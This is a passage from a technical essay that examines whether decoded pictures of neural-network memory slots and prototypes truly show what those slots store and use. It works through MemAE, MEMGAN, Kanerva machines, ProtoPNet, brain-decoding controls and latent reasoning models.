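A memory can also work well when its slots don't differ from one another. *RecMem* (2026) describes a recommender for an online marketplace. The recommender compresses a customer's older activity into 16 slots, written anew for each customer, and predicts the next item from these slots and the customer's 200 most recent interactions. The results below compare four rules for writing to the slots by Recall@10, the percentage of predictions in which the customer's actual next item was among the model's top ten.

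| Writing rule | Recall@10 | Average cosine similarity between slots |
|---|---|---|
| Gated blend of old and new content | 40.92 | 0.891 |
| Attention | 40.33 | about 1 |
| Attention with sharper or flatter focus (temperature 0.5) | 40.27 | about 1 |
| Erase, then write | 40.38 | about 1 |

Under three of the four rules, all 16 slots became nearly the same vector, yet performance dropped by only 0.54 to 0.65 points. If such a memory had a picture decoder, every decoded slot could look clear and meaningful even though the memory would hold one item 16 times. The addressing weights would also be meaningless, because any weights that sum to one would give nearly the same read.

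The loss is small in absolute terms, but so is the memory's total benefit. In the main comparison, the full model beat a separately trained model without a memory by 1.43 points (42.36 against 40.93). The gated model scored about 1.4 points lower in the test of writing rules than in the main comparison, so the two evidently used different set-ups, and the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

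*RecMem* credits the gated rule with preserving specialization among the slots, but the measurement shows only that the slots differ somewhat in direction. If the slots have similar lengths, an average similarity of 0.891 means that one shared direction accounts for about 90% of their squared length. The remaining 10% differs between slots, but this doesn't show that each slot holds a particular kind of information.

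Designers can train against collapse. *Learning Memory Guided Normality for Anomaly Detection* (Park, 2020) adds two training penalties. One pulls each encoded input toward its nearest slot, and the other keeps the nearest and second-nearest slots apart. Together they favor distinct slots that lie close to encoded inputs, which makes the memory work more like clustering.

### Memories that spread each item over many rows

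Some memories don't store items in separate slots. In the sparse distributed memory that Pentti Kanerva proposed in 1988, writing a pattern adds it to every row whose address is close enough to the pattern, so each row accumulates a sum. Suppose that pattern $a$ goes into rows 1 and 2, $b$ into rows 2 and 3, and $c$ into rows 1 and 3. Rows 1, 2 and 3 then hold $a + c$, $a + b$ and $b + c$. A query for $a$ selects rows 1 and 2, whose sum is $2a + b + c$. Pattern $a$ counts double and the other two partly cancel. This retrieval works better as the table grows. Row 2 alone is an equal mixture of $a$ and $b$, so a picture of it would show neither properly.

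In *The Kanerva Machine*, Wu, Wayne and colleagues (2018) built a neural version with an encoder and a decoder. They stored 32 images of handwritten characters at a time in a memory of 64 rows. They found that the reading weights were spread widely over the rows and that each pattern was superimposed on others.

The re-mixing argument holds exactly for this model. The weights come from a separate learned table of addresses, can be negative and need not sum to one. The model also keeps a matrix $U$ that describes how the rows vary together. If we replace $M$ with $AM$ and $U$ with $AUA^{\mathsf T}$, and change the addresses so that the weights $w$ become $wA^{-1}$, all reads, writes and training scores stay the same. The model fixes the length of each address, which limits how the new rows can be scaled but not how they can be mixed. Training therefore does not favor either table, so a picture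 of row 12 depends on which one the run happened to reach.

Decoding a single row of this memory also means giving the decoder a read that the model generally can't make. A key of 50 numbers determines all 64 weights, so most combinations of weights are impossible. Barring a coincidence, no key puts all the weight on one row.

Wu and colleagues decoded their published pictures from whole reads. They found the weights for two images, moved gradually from one set to the other, and decoded the read at each step. The images changed smoothly and remained meaningful. Spreading items over the rows didn't harm performance. The team compared the model with the Differentiable Neural Computer, a slot-based memory that they say often ends up reading and writing single slots. On the same storage task, their model's error bound fell below 70, while the slot-based model's best runs reached about 100.

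The meaningful unit can also be larger than a row. *Product Kanerva Machines* (2020) splits one such memory into several smaller ones, which can specialize in different information. Re-mixing the rows within a smaller memory leaves its contribution unchanged, so decoding its complete read makes more sense than decoding any single row.

### Units of writing in Memformer

A slot can be a unit when the model writes to memory even if it isn't one when the model reads. *Memformer* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2020) describes a language model that updates its memory after each segment of a document. The slots have separate histories because each one's update can draw on its own old content and the new text, but not on other slots, and each has its own learned bias that affects how fast it forgets.

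Wu and colleagues looked at where each slot's attention went during updates and roughly sorted the slots into three roles:

- **Keeping.** The slot attends to itself and doesn't change. In the middle of a document, 60% to 80% of slots do this.
- **Blending.** The slot combines its old content with information from the new text.
- **Replacing.** The slot attends only to the new text. Nearly all slots do this at the start of a document, and 5% to 10% do it later.

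The roles describe what happens to a slot at one step, and a slot that has kept its content for a while can start blending. The roles also don't identify the content. The researchers showed that one replacing slot attended to some names and verbs in a sample text, which is a hint about its content from a single example. When the model reads, every token can draw on all the slots at once in every encoder layer, so the re-mixing problem returns.

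Memformer's results on generating digit images also suggest that much of a memory's benefit may not depend on having separate slots. The score (lower is better) was 1.745 without a memory, 1.627 with one slot and 1.594 with 64 slots, so a single slot gave more than three quarters of the improvement that 64 slots gave. The version without a memory also did about half as much computation, which may explain part of its poor score.

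### When a slot is a unit

Many memories read only one slot or a few slots at a time, and the re-mixing argument does not apply to those that read only one. If each read puts all its weight on one slot, and the model uses every slot, then the new weights $wA^{-1}$ must also put all their weight on one slot. This is possible only if $A$ just reorders the rows. The decoder then receives exactly the row that a researcher would decode, as in the diffusion models that take a single slot plus noise.

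Such a slot is a unit of the mechanism but not necessarily a natural category in the data. When the codes for nines are spread evenly from 2 to 3 and each read uses one slot, the best two slots are at 2.25 and 2.75. The model switches between them at 2.5, although the nines have no boundary there. A researcher who decoded the two slots would see a more upright nine and a more slanted one, and might wrongly conclude that the data contain two styles.

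The reply holds only in part for reads that mix a few slots. The sparse autoencoders used sparse combinations and still found different rows in each run. Better performance from sparse reads doesn't settle whether a single slot is meaningful either, because sparsity can also help models without slots. Gong and colleagues tested an autoencoder that had no memory but was trained with a penalty on large encoder outputs. On the UCSD-Ped2 surveillance videos, it scored 92.9%, the same as an autoencoder with a memory but without sparse reads, and less than the full MemAE.

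The value of a picture of one slot depends on how close that slot comes to making up the whole read in ordinary use. Researchers can check this by recording each slot's largest weight, after shrinkage, over the training data. If a slot's weight sometimes gets close to 1, the model could produce that picture itself. If the weight never exceeds 0.4, the picture may show the decoder's response to an unfamiliar input, and the slot's distance from the nearest real read would indicate how unfamiliar. To support a claim that the slots correspond to patterns in the data, researchers also need to retrain the model from a different random seed and see whether the same slots come back.

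## How much of the picture comes from the decoder

Even when a model reads one slot at a time, the decoder may supply much of what people see in the picture, so Premise 2, that the content was in the slot, needs its own test. A clean, recognisable picture is weak evidence for that premise, because its sharpness depends heavily on the decoder's training.

### One uncertain pixel

A handwritten nine often differs from a four only in the stroke that closes the top. Take a pixel on that stroke that is on (1) in every nine and off (0) in every four. Suppose that the training data contain equally many fours and nines, and that a certain latent vector leaves some doubt about the digit: 70% of the images with this vector are nines and 30% are fours. If the decoder gives the pixel a brightness of $a$, its average squared error there is

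$$0.7\,(1-a)^2 + 0.3\,a^2,$$

which is lowest at $a = 0.7$.

| What the decoder outputs for this vector | Average squared error | Does the value occur in real images? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0.21 | No |
| Always 1 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1 with a probability of 70%, otherwise 0 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 1 with a probability of 50%, otherwise 0, whatever the vector | 0.50 | Yes |

Squared-error training favors the first row, a gray pixel that no real digit has. For a whole image, the best output is the average of all the images compatible with the vector, weighted by their probability. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, call this average the expected pre-image. They trained decoders on vectors from existing vision systems and took the amount of blur as a sign of what each vector leaves undetermined. In the example, the gray stroke shows that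 a nine is more likely given the vector, but not certain.

Adversarial training penalizes the gray pixel because the second network can learn that real digits don't contain it, so the generator does better with a 0 or a 1. If the generator receives only the vector and no random noise, it produces the same crisp digit every time, probably a nine, and the picture doesn't show the 30% chance of a four. More troubling, a decoder that ignores the vector and draws fours and nines at random (last row of the table) produces pictures that look just as real.

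In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that this conflict is general. Near the limit of what is possible, a method can lower its average error only by making its outputs less realistic. For squared error, picking at random from the compatible images gives perfect realism at exactly twice the smallest possible error, as in the third row. They also combined the two kinds of training in networks that clean up very noisy digits. As they gave the adversarial part more weight, the results went "from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate".

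One network can produce both smooth and sharp pictures from the same input. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, trained a network to remove noise from photographs of faces, with a setting that controls how sharp the result is. At one end of the setting's range, the network returns a smooth face with low error, and at the other, a sharp face with higher error. Since the noisy photograph is the same in both cases, the extra sharpness isn't extra information about the original face.

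Blur can also occur without ambiguity if the decoder is too small or poorly trained, or if the vector is unlike those it received in training, which may be why MemAE's decoded nines are noisy. Dosovitskiy and Brox got blurry pictures when they decoded the upper layers of AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. To check whether the decoder was at fault, they trained decoders of the same design while letting AlexNet's parameters change too, and the pictures became much more accurate. Decoders of that design could therefore produce better pictures, so much of the blur came from information that AlexNet had discarded.

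### What a slot can't supply

Squared-error decoders also add content. Dosovitskiy and Brox used three older methods, which record such things as the direction of edges, to describe grayscale versions of photographs. They then trained decoders to recover the color originals from these descriptions. The descriptions contained no color, yet the decoders often colored sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left some areas gray, such as people's clothes and skin, and occasionally produced a wrong color. The correct colors came from the decoders' priors, so a detail can be true of the original image without having been in the vector.

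Information theory makes the point precisely. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, on average. Let $X$ be an input that the network has stored, $S$ the slot that holds it, and $Y$ the decoded picture. If the decoder knows about $X$ only through the slot, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;S).$$

By the data-processing inequality, no processing of the slot can add information about the stored input. If a slot can take only four values, it holds at most two bits. A decoder could still turn each value into a detailed photograph with millions of pixels. However much the four photographs differed, a viewer could learn from them only which of four groups the stored image belonged to. Any further detail would come from the decoder, including the details that change when the slot changes.

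If the decoder learned from the same images as the slots, as in MemAE, its parameters $\theta$ also contain information about those images, and the inequality becomes $I(X;Y) \le I(X;S,\theta)$. A decoded slot may then show a training image in perfect detail because the decoder has memorised it. The inequality without $\theta$ applies when the network writes a new memory for an input the decoder has never seen.

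The limit is also too loose to show how much of the picture comes from the decoder in most real cases. MEMGAN, the anomaly detector mentioned earlier, uses slots of 64 numbers for handwritten digits. At the usual 32 bits per number, a slot can hold 2,048 bits. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels needs at most 784, so a slot could in principle hold the whole picture. Any information in the picture that is not in the slot must come from the decoder, but researchers need experiments to find out whether there is any.

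### How MEMGAN learns its slots

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*, describe MEMGAN as an improvement on MemAE and point to its decoded slots as part of the evidence. MEMGAN has an encoder $E$, a generator $G$ and a table $M$ of 50 slots. It reads the memory as MemAE does, but compares vectors by dot product instead of cosine similarity and has no shrinkage step. For a latent vector $z$, call the read vector $P(z)$. Training combines four losses:

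1. The adversarial loss uses a second network that receives an image together with a latent vector. For a real image the vector is the encoder's output, and for a generated image it is the mixture of slots from which the generator drew it. The second network tries to tell the two kinds of pair apart.
2. The reconstruction loss, $\|x - G(P(E(x)))\|$, is the distance between a normal image and the generator's output after a full read. The same distance later serves as the anomaly score.
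3. The projection loss, $\|E(x) - P(E(x))\|$, pulls the encoder's output and the read vector together, so that mixtures of slots can stand in for the codes of normal images.
4. The mutual information loss starts from random weights $\alpha$. The generator draws an image from the slots mixed in these proportions, the encoder turns the image back into a vector, and the memory computes new weights $\alpha'$. The loss is low when $\alpha'$ matches $\alpha$.

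Yang and colleagues trained one model for each digit and decoded its slots. The main figure shows eight of the 50 slots per digit, and a supplement shows all 50, more than the earlier studies published. The pictures are clean and varied. Next to them are four of MemAE's nines, which have gray dots in a background that should be black. Yang and colleagues credit two of their losses for the difference. They write that the adversarial loss guarantees that images from the slots are indistinguishable from normal data, and that the mutual information loss keeps the slots distinct and spreads them along the boundary of the region of normal data.

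### Are the slots corners of the normal data?

Yang and colleagues give a formal version of the claim about the boundary. They argue that in an ideally trained MEMGAN, the codes of normal images exactly fill the convex hull of the slots, and the slots are its corners. If so, the slots would have a definite relation to the data, which would be a reason to take their pictures seriously.

The proof that the slots end up at the corners replaces the mutual information loss used in training with an idealised term that penalises mixtures outside the region of normal codes. The numerical check uses the same idealised objective on points spread over a square, and the slots end up near the four corners. For the models trained on digits, the evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps in which the slots enclose most of the normal codes and lie near the edge of the cluster. The method that draws these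 maps, t-SNE, distorts the shape of the data, and Yang and colleagues say this makes stronger conclusions difficult.

Part of the claim would be true of almost any table of this size, even an untrained one. Three points in a plane are the corners of a triangle unless they lie on one line. Similarly, 50 points in a 64-dimensional space are almost always all corners of their convex hull. The substantive question is whether the codes of real images extend all the way to those corners.

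There is some reason to doubt that a decoded memory slot shows a typical normal image. MEMGAN draws its random mixtures of slots by applying a softmax to a random vector. If the numbers in that vector come from a standard normal distribution, the largest of the 50 weights is typically a little over a tenth and almost never exceeds a half. In theory, ideal training gives the codes of normal images the same distribution as these mixtures. Nearly all of the codes would then lie well inside the convex hull of the slots, and there would be hardly any training images near the slots themselves. Even if codes did reach the corners of the hull, where the slots are, a decoded slot would show an extreme case, such as an unusually slanted or narrow nine, rather than a typical one.

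### MEMGAN's digits against MemAE's

MEMGAN's training rewards realism directly, unlike MemAE's, so we would expect its adversarially trained generator to produce cleaner digits even if both models' slots held the same information. The cleaner pictures therefore don't show that MEMGAN's slots contain more of it.

The adversarial loss also does not guarantee that single slots decode to good digits, because it acts on mixtures. A softmax never puts all the weight on one slot, and random mixtures rarely come close. To decode single slots well, MEMGAN's generator must therefore produce good digits from vectors that it seldom or never received from the random mixtures. It may receive closer vectors in ordinary reads, since dot products can put nearly all the weight on one slot. One explanation is that the generator produces a clean digit from almost any nearby vector. The clean pictures would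 then be evidence of a strong prior, and random vectors should also decode to clean digits.

MEMGAN has some protection against a generator that ignores its input. The second network receives the latent vector along with the image, so it could detect that a slanted nine paired with the code for upright nines was generated. The mutual information loss also requires that the mixture be recoverable from the image. These losses tie the picture to the vector, but they don't show how many of the picture's visible details depend on the vector. As in memoryGAN, the agreement between the slots and their pictures is also a product of training.

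For the side-by-side comparison, Yang and colleagues took MemAE's pictures directly from the paper by Gong and colleagues. The two sets of pictures therefore come from models with different networks, numbers of slots and training, so the adversarial loss is only one of many possible causes of any difference between the pictures. Training MEMGAN with and without that loss, and decoding every slot each time, would be a much better test.

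Finally, clearer pictures didn't always go with better anomaly detection. MemAE's four pictures were noisy nines, yet on nines Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.3% for MemAE and 95.9% for MEMGAN. MemAE also did better on fives, the two tied on zeros, and MEMGAN did better on the other seven digits. The reported averages are 96.5% for MEMGAN and 95.2% for MemAE, although MEMGAN's ten scores average 96.3%. More than half of MEMGAN's lead comes from the eights, where it scored 93.5% against 86.9%. The MemAE scores presumably come from a new training run, not from the model that drew the noisy nines, since Gong and colleagues published only an average and divided the data differently.

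### Prototypes that learn to decode well

A slot can also become recognisable by moving to a place where the decoder works well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a classifier around this idea. It has 15 learned vectors called prototypes, each with 40 numbers. An encoder turns an image into a vector $z$, and the classifier measures the squared distance from $z$ to every prototype. A weighted sum of the distances gives a score for each digit. The decoder learns to reproduce the training images by minimising squared error. It decodes a prototype only when somebody wants to look at one, and it plays no part in classification.

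Two terms in the training objective control where the prototypes lie. With $m$ prototypes $p_j$ and $n$ training images, whose codes are $z_i$, they are

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \|p_j - z_i\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \|z_i - p_j\|^2.$$

$R_1$ is small when every prototype is close to the code of some training image. Such a prototype should decode to something like that image, because similar vectors decode to similar pictures. $R_2$ is small when every training image has a prototype near its code, which spreads the prototypes over the data.

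The decoded digits are sharp and mostly look like real handwriting, even though the decoder was trained with squared error. This fits the account of blur above, since a vector close to a real digit's code is compatible with few different images. Sharpness is also better evidence here than in MEMGAN, because squared error does not reward a decoder for guessing crisp details. The reconstructions were also accurate, with an average squared error of 4.22 per image, or about 0.005 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

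Li and colleagues tested the two terms on small pictures of cars seen from 11 angles, with one prototype per angle. When they removed $R_1$, or both terms, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they removed only $R_2$, some prototypes became similar to one another and the set no longer covered the data. Whether a prototype decodes to a recognisable car therefore depends on $R_1$, which the designers chose to include.

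Adding the prototypes had almost no effect on accuracy. The model classified 99.22% of 10,000 test digits correctly. A version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes got two more images right (99.24%), and a plain network that also lacked the decoder got one more right (99.23%). On the cars, the model scored 93.5% and a plain network 94.2%, a difference of one image out of 154. Li and colleagues conclude that a network can be interpretable without losing accuracy. The same figures show that you can't infer from high accuracy whether a network's internal vectors will decode to anything recognisable.

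$R_1$ supports Premise 2 better than an adversarial loss does, because it changes the vector and not just the drawing. But a viewer can still misread the result. All 11 decoded cars have the same average color, and Li and colleagues infer from this that color was unimportant to the network's prediction of the angle. The decoder may be filling in an average color because the codes contain none, or the codes may contain color and each prototype may lie in the middle of a group of differently colored cars. If the decoder reconstructs individual cars in the right colors, the codes probably contain color.

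One of the digit prototypes also shows how little a picture may reveal about a vector's role. It looks like a two, and someone who saw only the picture would probably label it that way. In the classifier, distance from this prototype counts against a two with a weight of 2.69, but it counts more heavily against a seven (4.82) and an eight (4.14). Li and colleagues point out that the shape resembles a seven with its tail covered and an eight with two of its ends joined.

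### A digit from an empty memory

In the most extreme case, the memory is empty and a digit comes out anyway. Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of Semantic Completion in Generative Episodic Memory*, designed a network to imitate how people fill gaps in their memories with general knowledge. It works as follows:

1. Like other vector-quantized models, the network turns an image of a digit into a grid, 7 by 7 for plain digits, in which each cell holds the number of a row in a learned table.
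2. The memory trace keeps only the upper rows of this grid of numbers and discards the rest.
3. At recall, a second network fills in the missing numbers one at a time, choosing values that typically follow the ones already there.
4. A decoder turns the completed grid into an image.

When the trace contains most of the grid, the recalled image is faithful. When it contains less, the image is still plausible but may differ from the original. When the trace is empty, the second network makes up the whole grid, and the model still produces plausible images. In examples the team published later, these were recognisable digits from 1 to 9. Someone who saw only such an image could not tell that the memory had contributed nothing.

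The prior can replace what the model saw with what it usually sees. Fayyaz and colleagues trained the model on digits with shapes behind their lower half, using triangles for 0 to 3, squares for 4 to 6, and circles for 7 to 9. Then they showed it mismatched images, such as a five in front of circles. When the trace kept only about the upper half of the grid, it contained the digit but almost none of the background. The model then tended to fill in the usual squares, producing a picture that looked normal but had the wrong background. When the trace kept 63% of the grid, the model recalled the true background more often, and its mistakes were more often the usual background than the remaining shape.

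The prior was easy to isolate here because a separate network fills the gaps. Fayyaz and colleagues could switch that network off and leave the missing parts black, which shows what the trace contains. In MemAE and MEMGAN, the decoder interprets the vector and supplies the typical details in a single step, so nobody can turn off the second function and keep the first.

The same model can produce pictures whose content can't all come from the prior. Fayyaz and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder only on the digits 0 to 4, then gave them the digits 5 to 9 with the complete grid. The reconstructions were almost as recognisable as those of familiar digits. Because the decoder's training included none of the new digits, the arrangement of their strokes must have come from the grid. A recognisable nine from a decoder trained only on nines would not be evidence of this.

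### Controls for the decoder's contribution

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they use a brain scan to reconstruct what a person was looking at. One program translates the scan into a latent vector, and a generator turns the vector into an image. Modern generators make almost any result look like a photograph. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) uses this field as its worked example of false positives from generative AI, because genuine and spurious reconstructions look equally realistic. Several of the field's controls would also work for memory slots.

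The most basic check is to decode vectors that contain no relevant information. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) shuffled the measurements at each point in the brain separately, so that each artificial scan combined values from many different pictures. They then used a published procedure that generates five images per scan and keeps the one most similar to the picture the person saw. Some of the results were still convincing. For a memory, one could shuffle each column of the table separately, which gives rows with realistic numbers in every position but in combinations the model never learned. If these rows decode to nines as clean as those from the real slots, a recognisable nine is no evidence that a slot stores one. If they decode to noise, the picture depends on the combination of numbers in the slot, which rules out a decoder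 that draws a nine from any input.

Selection played a large part in that result. If one random output in five resembles the target, the best of five will resemble it about 67% of the time, because $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$. Showing every slot in the table, as in MEMGAN, or slots chosen at random, as in MemAE, avoids this problem.

A recovery check tests whether the decoder is accurate enough for the details of its images to be meaningful. The researcher encodes a known image, decodes the result and compares it with the original. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators the true latent vectors of a picture, two recent methods returned images with a similar meaning but a different appearance, while an older and simpler method came close to the original. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) recommends this check because a decoder that fails it limits the accuracy of the whole procedure, however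 good the vectors are. If a decoder can't reproduce the shape of a known nine, there is no reason to trust the shape of a nine it decodes from a slot. A decoder that passes may still be inaccurate on slots, since they may lie far from the codes of real images.

In a re-encoding test, the researcher passes the decoded picture back through the encoder and checks whether the result is closer to the original slot than to any other. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) applied such a test to a generator that draws images from a vision model's vectors. A match rules out a generator that ignores its input, but it doesn't rule out invented details that the encoder ignores. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) explains that several pictures can fit one vector equally well because vision networks are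 designed to discard some differences between images. Its method searches for a picture that produces a given vector, and different random starting points lead to different pictures. As with memoryGAN's families of images, the vector doesn't determine the details that change between attempts. Re-encoding would be a weaker test than usual for MEMGAN, because the mutual information loss trains the model to pass it.

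Finding the nearest training image helps distinguish a copy from a blend or an invention. Shirakawa and colleagues searched the training set of a popular collection of brain scans and found pictures very similar to the test pictures, down to the layout. A method could therefore score well on that collection by reproducing scenes from the training set. For a slot, two searches are useful, one for the training image that looks most like the decoded picture and one for the training image whose code is closest to the slot. The second search doesn't involve the decoder, so if it finds an upright nine and the decoded slot shows a slanted one, the slant may come from the decoder. If both searches find the same image, the decoded picture is probably a fair likeness of a training image, though the details could still be stored in the decoder's parameters.

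Training a second decoder separately on the same frozen vectors can reveal errors specific to the first. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared their decoder with an earlier method, by Mahendran and Vedaldi, that searches for an image matching the vector. For AlexNet's upper layers, the earlier method produced sharper pictures but lost the colors and positions of the objects. The new decoder's pictures were blurrier but kept both, even for photographs outside its training set. The vectors therefore contained information that was missing from the sharper pictures, so a detail missing from one decoder's picture may still be in the slot. Agreement between two decoders is less conclusive, because both may have learned in training that grass is green and may color it green whether or not the slot stores the color. The comparison is stronger if the second decoder is trained on different data, such as every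 digit except nine.

Researchers can also measure roughly how much of the vector a good picture requires. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) compressed brain scans before passing them to the generator. One system kept between 75% and 100% of its original score, depending on the measure of similarity, when about 14,000 numbers were reduced to 50. They also ran the system on random input, to find the lowest score its prior could achieve, and on the true latent vectors, to find the highest score the generator allowed. On one measure these limits were 0.48 and 0.88, so a score of 0.68 is only halfway between them. For a memory that is written anew for each input, the same method would show how many numbers per slot the picture depends on. If the decoder still produces a clean digit when a slot is reduced from 64 numbers to two, most of the digit's visible detail must come from the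 decoder.

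## Does the model use what the picture shows?

Suppose that a slot is a separate unit and that the picture decoded from it, a nine with a long tail, accurately shows what it contains. The network may still make no use of the tail. Testing Premise 3, that the model uses the content, requires separating three facts about a slot:

- what the slot decodes to
- which inputs make the network read it
- what changes in the output when someone alters it

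Decoding shows only what a slot contains, and addressing weights show only how strongly the network reads it. For example, a slot that decodes to a nine might get a high weight when the input is a four or a nine because the network needs only the vertical stroke they share. Deleting the slot might still not change the output, because another slot supplies the same stroke.

### Switching the memory off

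*Learning to Generate with Memory* reports an early test of the third kind. In the paper's model, the memory supplements a vector $h_g$ computed from the layer above. To disable the memory, Li, Zhu and Zhang set every number in the read vector $h_m$ to 1, first in one of the two memory layers and then in both, and looked at the digits the model generated. The main shape of each digit hardly changed, but some local detail disappeared.

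Disabling the memory did not destroy the digits, so their main shape evidently came from $h_g$, not from the slots. The decoded slots would have led us to expect the opposite, since they are mostly sketches of whole digits.

However, Li, Zhu and Zhang disabled the memory in the main model, whereas the slot pictures come from the simplified variant. The simplified variant's slots may supply more of the digit than the main model's do, or the layers below the memory may turn almost any vector into something like a digit. Disabling the memory in the simplified variant would help decide between these explanations.

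Setting $h_m$ to 1 also doesn't remove the memory completely. The linear part of the main model's combining step is

$$a = a_1 + a_2 \odot h_m + a_3 \odot h_g + a_4 \odot h_g \odot h_m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number and $a_1$ to $a_4$ are learned. With ones in place of $h_m$, this becomes $(a_1 + a_2) + (a_3 + a_4) \odot h_g$. The memory now contributes the same thing to every image. If 1 is an unusual value for the numbers in $h_m$, some of the lost detail could be damage from an unfamiliar input. The average of $h_m$ over many images would have been a safer replacement. The test also switches off every slot at once, so it can't show what any one slot does.

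Li, Zhu and Zhang compared the model with a separately trained network that has no memory. On images with missing pixels, the model with a memory filled in the pixels with 2% to 4% less squared error. This comparison measures what the memory adds to the design. It doesn't measure how much the finished model depends on the memory, because a network trained without one can learn another way to do the job. Disabling the memory after training measures that dependence.

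### What triggers a match

Networks that classify images by comparing them with stored prototypes provide the clearest evidence about what makes a network select a slot. ProtoPNet, a bird classifier from 2019, turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, one per region, and compares each with ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Near the end of training, it replaces every prototype with the code of the most similar patch from a training photograph of that species. The picture of a prototype is therefore a real piece of a photograph. For a region's vector $z$ and a prototype $p$, the similarity score is

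$$s(z, p) = \log\frac{\|z - p\| + 1}{\|z - p\| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The score is high when the vectors are close and approaches zero as they move apart.

A person who sees a stored image of a head next to a highlighted head in a new photograph will conclude that the two matched because both are heads. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested that conclusion with two experiments.

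In the first experiment, the researchers started from photographs that the network classified correctly, such as one in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, searching for changes that would raise the prototype's similarity to the stomach and lower its similarity to the head. People can't see these changes, and the network still recognised the species, but the head prototype now matched the stomach. On 200 photographs, the researchers tried to move the match of each of the five strongest prototypes. They succeeded with at least one of the five on 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks on deliberately disturbed photographs cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8%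 for the second.

Because the team designed the noise to fool the network, this experiment shows what a match can respond to, not necessarily what it responds to in ordinary photographs. The second experiment is more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 alone, as could happen if photographs came from different sources. After training, the best-matching prototype's score was much lower for original test photographs than for compressed versions of them, although people can hardly tell the two apart. Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs had the same compression as the training photographs, and 45% to 50% when none were compressed. The networks had learned to use traces of compression to identify species, and this wasn't visible in the pictures of the prototypes. Compressing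 training photographs at random removed most of the difference in accuracy and made the scores more stable, but didn't fully solve the problem.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They consider the noise result unsurprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such noise, and think the compression result matters more in practice. They tested only ProtoPNet, on one collection of bird images.

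One reply, *This Looks Like Those* (2023), illustrates each prototype with several image patches so that viewers can look for what the patches have in common. In a user study, participants scored 62.1% with these explanations and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's, a score not significantly better than guessing. More pictures can narrow down which visible feature matters, but they wouldn't reveal a feature that people can't see, such as compression.

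In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found that newer prototype networks have similar problems. They replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT, one such bird classifier, with the closest-matching codes of patches from car photographs. The altered network still recognised bird species with 85% accuracy, while its explanations consisted of pieces of cars. Classification depends on where the prototype vectors lie, and codes of car parts can evidently lie in suitable positions. Good accuracy therefore can't confirm that a prototype's picture shows what the classifier uses. The result doesn't mean that ordinary bird prototypes are equally misleading, because Baniecki and Biecek manipulated the network deliberately and had full access to it.

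Even accurate pictures can leave out what decided the result. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. In one photograph, the royal-beak prototype scores 8 and no other prototype scores above 3. The weighted totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses royal. In another, the royal beak again scores 8, but two emperor features score 6 and 7. The totals are now 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses emperor. An explanation that displays only the best match would show a royal beak both times.

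Soria and colleagues also calculated how many of the top prototypes it takes to guarantee a network's decision. The average was 9 for handwritten digits, 41 for CIFAR-10 and 239 for birds. They conclude that the ten strongest are usually not enough. This standard is strict because the guarantee must hold for every combination of scores that fits the explanation, including combinations that real photographs may never produce.

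### Vectors that language models write for themselves

Many language models write out their reasoning as text before they answer. A latent reasoning model instead feeds the internal vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. Later steps can use these vectors, so they resemble memory slots that the model writes anew for each question. In one such model, Coconut, training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with vectors. Another, CODI, learns written and latent reasoning together, and training aligns an internal vector from the latent version with its counterpart from the written version.

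Researchers often read the vectors by vocabulary projection, which uses the model's own output layer to rank words by how well they fit a vector. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) first tested whether the models need the vectors at all. The researchers trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small language models to use six vectors per question. Then they ended the reasoning after zero to five vectors and compared the answers with those after all six. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any vectors to reach their final answer. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. On arithmetic problems, the latent models needed at least some of their vectors.

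Latent reasoning had no consistent advantage over immediate answers when the same model could do both. On one set of logic puzzles, a Coconut model scored 98.0% and a separately trained model that answered immediately scored 76.0%, but only the Coconut model had learned from worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models that could answer immediately, reason in text or reason in vectors. In these models, latent reasoning and immediate answers differed by at most 0.4 points on the logic puzzles. On arithmetic, latent reasoning was ahead by 5.9 and 0.9 points in two models and behind by 0.3 and 2.4 in the other two.

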